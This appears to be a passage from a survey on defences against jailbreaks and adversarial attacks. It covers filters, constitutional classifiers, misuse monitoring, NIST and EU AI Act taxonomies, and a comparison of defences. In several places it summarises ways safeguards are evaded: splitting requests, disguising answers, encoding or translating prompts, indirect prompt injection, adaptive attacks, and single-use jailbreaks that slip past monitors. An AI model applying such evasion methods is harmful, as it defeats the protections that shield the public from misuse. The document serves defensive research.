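The newer attacks were more successful against every defence, but the method of Pu and colleagues still stopped about 96% of them. How well it generalised depended on the attacks used in training. Training on manipulations from two attacks that hide a request inside another task helped against attacks with a similar structure, while other combinations helped less. Similarity to the training attacks had mattered in the same way for the image defence Defense-VAE.

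*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adjusts 20% of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The defence multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between one fifth and five that depends on the prompt. It simultaneously learns which heads to adjust and by how much.

Trained on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, AttentionSwitch raised the average rejection rate for harmful prompts from 71.2% to 96.6% across five models and nine attack types. Six of the nine attacks were absent from training, but five of those six use automated optimisation, as one of the training attacks does. The sixth, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request in fluent text. On OpenChat, AttentionSwitch rejected 91% to 97% of prompts from the five unseen optimisation attacks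 and 82% from PAIR. It rejected only 74% of human-written jailbreaks, even though the training data included five of them. Whether an attack appeared in training was therefore a poor predictor of how well the defence handled it.

Obidov and colleagues also ran two attacks that adapted to the defended model. The average rejection rate was 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for undefended models. They had trained this version on plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so the stronger attacks may not be the only reason for the lower figure.

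In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a jailbreak detector without using any jailbreaks. At each layer, the detector compares a prompt with a fixed collection of reference prompts and records how highly the harmless ones rank among its neighbours. They expect a jailbreak to start out close to malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The detector learns the usual pattern from harmless prompts and flags departures from it. It still needs some openly malicious requests for comparison, so the defender must know what kinds of harm to look for.

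On Llama2-7B, the detector's average AUROC over ten attacks was 0.94. In one test, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Adaptive attackers have beaten many published safeguards for language models, but this detector still caught 85% of jailbreaks designed to evade it.

A false-positive rate of 5% is too high for most public services. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a detector with this rate that catches 95% of jailbreaks would flag about 50,900 of every million prompts, and only 950 of those would be jailbreaks.

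### Rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed looking for new jailbreaks in use and blocking each one soon after it appears. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a few examples of a successful jailbreak.
2. Use a language model to write 1,000 similar prompts with different harmful goals.
3. Train a filter on these prompts, together with harmless ones, and place it in front of the main model.

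The filter was tested on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After it was given one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. For new variants of the strategies, it fell by 93.6%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Generating more prompts from each example helped a lot.

Peng and colleagues call the variants out-of-distribution, but each one modifies a strategy that the filter has already seen, so the test does not measure protection against a strategy the filter has not seen. They also chose the variants, so the results don't show what an attacker could do by repeatedly probing the updated filter.

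Another version of the defence used text patterns written by a language model instead of a trained filter. It also worked well on further attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained filter did. Signatures of known spam were also weak against variants.

A more recent repair dealt with a single jailbreak technique, the one that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The figure does not cover other techniques.

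### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to cover a whole area of harm in advance. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed, and use language models to generate training examples from it. The classifiers are trained on these examples to detect content that breaks the rules. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

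An older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads the response together with the prompt.

The final system has two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

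Wei and colleagues argued that a filter weaker than the model it protects will miss inputs that only the model can understand. A probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the model's own processing of the text. On stored jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from a separate language model, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about such weapons. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. They called a jailbreak that succeeded on more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability".

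| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in the final system, and would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would have been 48%. The evidence that the final system needs less computation is much clearer.

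In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no tester found a universal jailbreak. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so whether it counts as universal depends on which threshold they apply.

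Test results also depend on who does the testing. Against the two-stage system without a probe, paid testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Broad coverage or fast repair

Fast repair makes sense because nobody can list all the possible attacks. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke one of the strongest defences within hours of its release. Blocking one family of attacks in advance may also achieve little. In Wei and colleagues' tests, every role-play attack failed against Claude v1.3, probably because its developers had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Other attacks still succeeded on every request.

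A repair, however, like other reactive defences, comes too late to stop the first successful attack. For fraud or spam, where an attacker needs thousands of answers, blocking a technique after the first few uses prevents most of the damage. But one complete set of instructions might be enough for a biological weapon, and an attacker with that aim also has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret and use it only once.

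Repair also depends on noticing the attack. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A jailbreak that evades the monitor once is likely to do so again, so three uses in a row would go unnoticed more often than the roughly 1% of the time expected if each use had an independent 78% chance of being noticed. The 78% also excludes any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

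Defences with broad coverage also have gaps, some of them non-technical. A classifier's measured robustness applies only to the traffic it is run on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons were inactive for those chats, over 11 months.

The two approaches work best together. The exchange classifier was a repair made after testers found two ways past the older system, but it addressed a general weakness instead of blocking individual prompts. When a single answer could cause a catastrophe, the stronger case is for broad coverage before release, with monitoring to find what it misses. A developer can rely more on repair when harm builds up over many uses, provided the model runs on the developer's own servers. Developers cannot force people who have downloaded a model's parameters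 to install a fix.

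## How reviews and standards arrange attacks and defences

Developers, testers and regulators need shared names for attacks, and reviews and standards provide them by sorting attacks along a few axes. Many of these schemes build on one that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006, which has three axes:

- Influence: the attacker either changes the training data (a causative attack) or only sends inputs to a trained model (an exploratory attack).
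- Security violation: the attacker either gets harmful inputs past the system (integrity) or causes so many errors that people can no longer use it (availability).
- Specificity: the attacker needs an error on particular inputs, or on any inputs that will do.

In 2011 Huang and colleagues added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker extracts confidential information. With two kinds of influence, three violations and two ends of the specificity axis, the scheme has twelve cells. The dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes, for example, are both causative availability attacks and differ only in specificity.

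Biggio and Roli sort attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They keep the older axes, placing violation and specificity under goal and influence under capability. They add knowledge as a separate axis and divide specificity into the choice of inputs and the choice of wrong output.

*A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks against Machine Learning* (Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues, 2019) divides an attack into three phases. Preparation covers what the attacker knows and which kind of algorithm they attack. Manifestation covers the attack's specificity, whether it uses poisoning or evasion, and whether several attackers work together. Evaluation describes the study more than the attack, because it covers how researchers measured the damage.

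Karunanayake and colleagues classify by the input instead of the attacker. Their axes measure how much an input differs from the training data in appearance and in class, so one scheme covers a perturbed photograph, a cartoon and an unknown object.

### The NIST taxonomy

In 2019, NIST published a draft taxonomy by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST replaced it in 2023 with a series whose current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

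The taxonomy has two parts, one for each type of system. Predictive AI includes classifiers and models that estimate a number, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.

| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker violates | Availability, integrity or privacy | The same, or the developer's limits on use |
| What the attacker may control | Training data, labels, the model, its source code, test inputs, queries | Training data, the model, queries, outside material that the model reads |
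| Main kinds of attack | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks | Poisoning, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |

Misuse needs its own category because a jailbreak can succeed without obviously violating the other three properties. The attacker overcomes a restriction that the developer placed on the model, but the service stays available, nobody's data leaks, and the model gives the answer the attacker asked for.

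The same technique can appear under several goals, so readers cannot infer what an attacker wanted from the attack's name. The taxonomy's index lists direct prompt injection under all four goals for generative AI, because an attacker can use it to disable a service, distort its answers, extract secrets or obtain forbidden content.

The division by type of system also has borderline cases. Vassilev and colleagues note that people use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer reviews, and someone adds a sentence to a bad review telling the model to mark it as good. This is evasion, because an altered input changes a classification. It is also indirect prompt injection, because a third party has placed instructions in material the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues put these two classes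 of attack in separate halves of their taxonomy and recommend different defences for each.

The schemes record different facts about the same attack. The stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" are an exploratory integrity attack in Barreno and colleagues' scheme. In the NIST taxonomy, they are an evasion attack on predictive AI, made at deployment by someone who controls the test inputs. In Karunanayake and colleagues' scheme, they cause a covariate shift. Of these schemes, only Biggio and Roli's records that the attacker wanted that particular speed limit.

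NIST is revising the taxonomy, and Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents and indexes these attacks separately. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Its abstract lists the same axes as before, so the revision appears to extend the taxonomy to more systems without rearranging it.

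### Where the three distinctions appear

| Scheme | Out-of-distribution inputs | Known and unknown attacks | Targeted and untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Not an axis | Not an axis | An axis, but for the choice of inputs |
| Biggio and Roli | Discussed as inputs that a classifier can reject | Discussed through reactive and proactive defence | Separate fields for inputs and output |
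| Pitropakis and colleagues | Not an axis | Not an axis | An axis, but for the choice of inputs |
| Karunanayake and colleagues | The basis of the scheme | Not an axis | Not an axis |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Discussed as an open challenge | Discussed under evaluation | A detail of evasion |

None of these schemes has an axis for known and unknown attacks, because whether an attack is known depends on the defender and the date. Listing an attack as unknown would also make it known to every reader. The distinction belongs in the description of a defence and its tests, and Vassilev and colleagues put it there. They write that a defence's effectiveness depends partly on how it handles unforeseen attacks, so its designers should try to break it themselves. They add that designers often do this badly because it takes so much time.

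The NIST taxonomy discusses out-of-distribution inputs several times. In the discussion of open challenges, Vassilev and colleagues accept that an adversarial example may come from inside or outside the training distribution, and cite Fang and colleagues' impossibility result for overlapping distributions. In the half on generative AI, they use the idea to group jailbreaks. Attackers can take a request outside the range of safety training by encoding it, changing its characters or words, or transforming the whole prompt, for instance by translating it into a less common language.

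#### Two meanings of "targeted" in one taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in two senses. An evasion attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the output class. Targeted poisoning, which has its own identifier in the index, changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs. A search of the document for "targeted attack" finds both meanings, with no warning that they differ.

In their account of evasion, Vassilev and colleagues first define adversarial examples as inputs whose classification can change to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". This would exclude untargeted attacks, but a page later they allow both targeted and untargeted attacks, and they list DeepFool as an untargeted evasion attack.

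The attacker's choice of output is arguably a detail. Targeted and untargeted attackers need the same access, can use almost the same algorithm and violate the same property. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one under the same threat model. If the taxonomy had a separate class for each variation, it would soon have too many classes to be useful.

However, the attacker's choice of output can change a measured result more than some distinctions the taxonomy makes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's hardest targets required an l2 change about seven times as large as the easiest ones did. The taxonomy gives black-box evasion its own identifier, although it is also a variation on evasion. A defender who uses the taxonomy to describe a test would record that the attacker had only query access, but could leave out that every attack aimed at a random class.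 Two short fields under evasion, one for the inputs the attacker needs and one for the outputs they will accept, would fix this without adding a class.

Labels for the attacker's knowledge are also used inconsistently. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues count adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system. But many published "white-box" tests gave the attacker the classifier's parameters and ignored the detector in front of it. These are grey-box tests under the NIST definitions, so copying the label from the original paper overstates what the attacker knew.

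### Failures without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that occur "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". They also leave ordinary cyberattacks, such as breaking into the servers that run a model, to existing security taxonomies.

This scope follows from the axes. Fog has no goal, knowledge or capability, so a classifier's failure in fog would leave three of the five fields empty. A developer can reduce errors in fog by collecting foggy photographs, and fog does not adapt to the defence. Against an attacker, a developer can also limit queries, ban accounts and keep information secret, but these measures do not reduce errors in fog.

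Because the scheme depends on the attacker's aims and not on the size of a perturbation, it can also include attacks that a scheme limited to small pixel changes would miss. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or images and videos of other people. Later, according to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

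The main objection to the taxonomy is that it has no place for failures whose cause is still unknown, which operators still have to log. An operator who finds a misread stop sign, for example, often can't tell whether the stickers on it were meant to fool the model. The taxonomy also encourages developers to assign ordinary errors and attacks to different teams. If an attacker then submits unaltered inputs that the model already gets wrong, each team might leave the problem to the other.

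Leaving out ordinary failures can also hide a defence's drawbacks. Adversarial training usually raises the error rate on clean images, and those extra errors may affect far more people than attacks do. Vassilev and colleagues address this separately from the taxonomy by recommending that researchers compare defences on both accuracy and robustness. A defence is "Pareto inefficient" if another one is better on one measure and no worse on the other.

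This comparison does not always settle which defence to choose. Among the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 models, for example, doubling the budget and adding the variation penalty both raise union accuracy but lower clean accuracy, so none of the models is Pareto inefficient. Most defenders would still prefer the penalty, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 15 for a similar gain in union accuracy. That judgement depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

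The narrow scope therefore suits a list of attacks, but a developer who uses it to plan a defence also needs a list of failures that nobody caused. An incident log needs to cover both, with a field for the cause that the operator can fill in later.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of failure. It requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring and border control, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It does not apply directly to AI in cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-safety law.

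Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise within it or in its surroundings. The paragraph suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

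The Act uses these terms differently from machine-learning researchers. Researchers use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under attack, which under the Act is mainly evidence about cybersecurity. A high score on RobustBench would therefore not show that a company's system complies with the robustness paragraph, because the score measures behaviour under crafted perturbations, not in rain or after a sensor fault.

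Because the paragraphs are separate, a developer can't meet one duty by pointing to the other. Together they cover a high-risk system's failures whether or not an attacker caused them, which avoids the gap in the NIST taxonomy. But some cases are still hard to classify. When odd formatting makes a hiring system misread an application, the failure belongs under paragraph 4 if the applicant was careless and under paragraph 5 if the applicant meant to mislead the system. Whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a system counts as an unauthorised third party is also open to argument, because the customer has permission to use the system, but not in that way.

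The Act is binding law, whereas Vassilev and colleagues state that the guidance in their NIST taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal standard. Neither sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, although under the Act the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's protection is "appropriate" therefore still has to choose a threat model.

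### Sorting defences by when they act

Reviews often divide defences into those that act before an attack and those that act after it, but they use "reactive" in two ways. Biggio and Roli call a defence reactive if its designer built it in response to an attack that had already happened. In the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples*, a defence is reactive if it detects or cleans adversarial inputs after the network has been built, and proactive if it makes the network itself more robust.

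If a company designs a detector by simulating attacks before release, the detector is proactive in Biggio and Roli's sense but reactive in the survey's. If the company retrains its classifier after a real attack, the labels are reversed. A clearer description would state when the designer learned of the attack and when the defence operates.

Vassilev and colleagues arrange defences differently in the two halves of their taxonomy. For predictive AI, they list defences under the attack that each one addresses. For generative AI, they list most defences by stage:

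- During training, developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or train it on attacks.
- During evaluation, they can measure its weaknesses with automated tests, expert testers and rewards for people who find flaws.
- During deployment, they can filter or reword inputs, combine answers to several altered versions of a prompt, monitor use, ban accounts and limit the number of queries.

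Evaluation results can determine what the developer allows the model to do, although evaluation does not itself stop an attack. Some deployment measures are adapted from defences for images. SmoothLLM, for instance, is based on randomised smoothing and combines a language model's answers to several randomly altered prompts. The proof for images does not carry over to prompts, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them.

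Other defences are designed to limit the damage when an attack gets through. A developer can stop a model that reads untrusted web pages from sending email, or let it exchange only certain kinds of data with a second model that has permission to send it. Such a defence works equally well against known and unknown attacks because it does not need to recognise them. Its coverage is defined by the actions it blocks rather than the inputs it detects. If the model can't send email, a prompt injection can't make it forward a message, but can still make it write a false summary.

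The argument for acting after deployment now has theoretical support. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI to show that no set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. One version of the original theorem shows that for any program that checks mathematical truths, there is a truth it cannot establish. NIST (2026) presented Vassilev's proof as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

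The theorem establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it, so a defence could still stop most attackers by making the search harder. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that, despite earlier impossibility results, testing before release remains useful because it can raise the effort an attack takes above what most attackers are willing or able to spend.

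### Sorting defences by what they guarantee

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. One is adversarial training, an empirical defence, which means that the evidence for it comes from tests. The other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, are certified defences, which rest on a proof.

In formal verification, a program analyses a network's calculations to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the answer. Reluplex, an early example, turns the question into logical and arithmetic constraints and searches for a solution, which would be an adversarial example. If no solution exists, the network is safe on that input. Vassilev and colleagues list three limits of formal verification: it needs a lot of computation, struggles with large networks and can analyse only some operations.

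They also state that the stronger the attacks used in adversarial training, the more resilient the model becomes. This is fair if "stronger" means a better search within a fixed budget, but it can be false if it means a larger budget. In Hou and Liu's tests, a network trained at 1/255 withstood attacks of that size better than one trained at 8/255 did.

### Why neither scheme determines the threats covered

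Classifying defences by when they act and what kind of guarantee they offer can group together defences that cover different threats. ATOM and ATD both train on attacked outliers before deployment, and both rely on tests for their guarantees. But when an attacker alters normal images, ATD remains largely effective and ATOM fails, because only ATD trains on such attacks.

Certified defences differ in the same way. GOOD certifies low confidence on out-of-distribution images under l-infinity changes, and randomised smoothing certifies a classifier's answer under l2 changes. Part of a certificate does carry over from one distance to another. If an image has n values, then any change δ satisfies

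$$\|\delta\|_2 \leq \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A certificate for l2 changes below R also covers l-infinity changes below R/√n, where n is the number of values in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An l2 radius of 0.5 then guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level out of 255. Changing every value by one level therefore falls outside the certificate, although the model may well withstand it.

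Defences of different kinds also sometimes address the same threat. Adversarial training changes the network before deployment, while the purifier AMRM-Pure cleans each image as it arrives. Researchers have tested both on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. A review that puts them in separate chapters makes it harder for someone choosing a defence against that threat to compare them directly.

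### Five defences on one card

A description with the same fields for every defence makes the differences visible. The five examples are:

- Adversarial training: the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.
- Randomised smoothing: the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues, at an l2 radius of 0.5.
- ATOM: the CIFAR-10 detector of Chen and colleagues, trained to reject altered outliers.
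- Perceptual adversarial training: the CIFAR-10 network trained at a perceptual budget of 1.
- Input filter: the jailbreak classifier of Hawkins and colleagues, which reads prompts before a language model does.

In the table, "claimed" means the designers state or prove that the defence covers the threat. "Tested" means someone measured how the defence performs against the threat, whether or not it did well. "Unknown" means these proofs and tests do not show whether the defence covers the threat.

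| Defence | Changes it is meant to withstand | Other kinds of change | Attacker's goal | Unaltered out-of-distribution inputs | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Tested: 44% correct | Tested: 1% correct under all of twelve attacks | Tested: any wrong class | Unknown | Tested |
| Randomised smoothing | Claimed, with proof: 49% correct | Unknown | Claimed, with proof: any wrong class | Unknown | Claimed, with proof |
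| ATOM | Tested: accepts 21% of attacked images | Tested: accepts 25% of corrupted images | Tested: fails if the goal is rejection | Tested: accepts 2% | Tested |
| Perceptual training | Claimed; tested at half the budget: 10% correct | Unknown | Tested: any wrong class | Unknown | Tested |
| Input filter | Unknown | Tested: catches 92% to 100% of withheld types | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The percentages are not comparable between rows because the datasets, attacks and measures differ. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured the 1% for adversarial training on a similar network, not the original one. ATOM's figures are for a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

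A table that used only the first two sorting schemes would put adversarial training, ATOM and perceptual training in the same cell, because the defender prepares all three before deployment and none has a proof. Their entries on the card have little in common. ATOM is the only one of the three with a result for unfamiliar images, and the only one where the attacker may want an input to be rejected.

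In three of the rows, the entries for out-of-distribution inputs are "unknown" because an ordinary classifier always returns one of its training classes. It therefore gives a photograph of an unfamiliar object a wrong label unless the defender adds a way to reject it. Randomised smoothing can certify that wrong label. If the classifier labels nearly all noisy copies of a mailbox photograph as a speed limit sign, the proof guarantees that no small l2 change to the photograph will change that label.

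The tests of perceptual training do not support the full breadth claimed for it. Its results for shifted pixels and altered colours do not belong in the column for other kinds of change, because those attacks lie largely within the set used in training. On a card that recorded only the intended changes, this defence would rank as the broadest of the image classifiers.

The filter has the most unknown entries, despite its high catch rates. Hawkins and colleagues counted the prompts it flagged, but this does not show how many of the others would have obtained a harmful answer. There is no agreed perturbation set for prompts, so the field for intended changes contains no budget. The tests on withheld types also do not show what an attacker could do by rewriting a prompt until the filter accepted it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool detectors of this kind too, and that a detector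 built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A developer could fill in the last field by giving testers the filter and counting the harmful answers they obtain.
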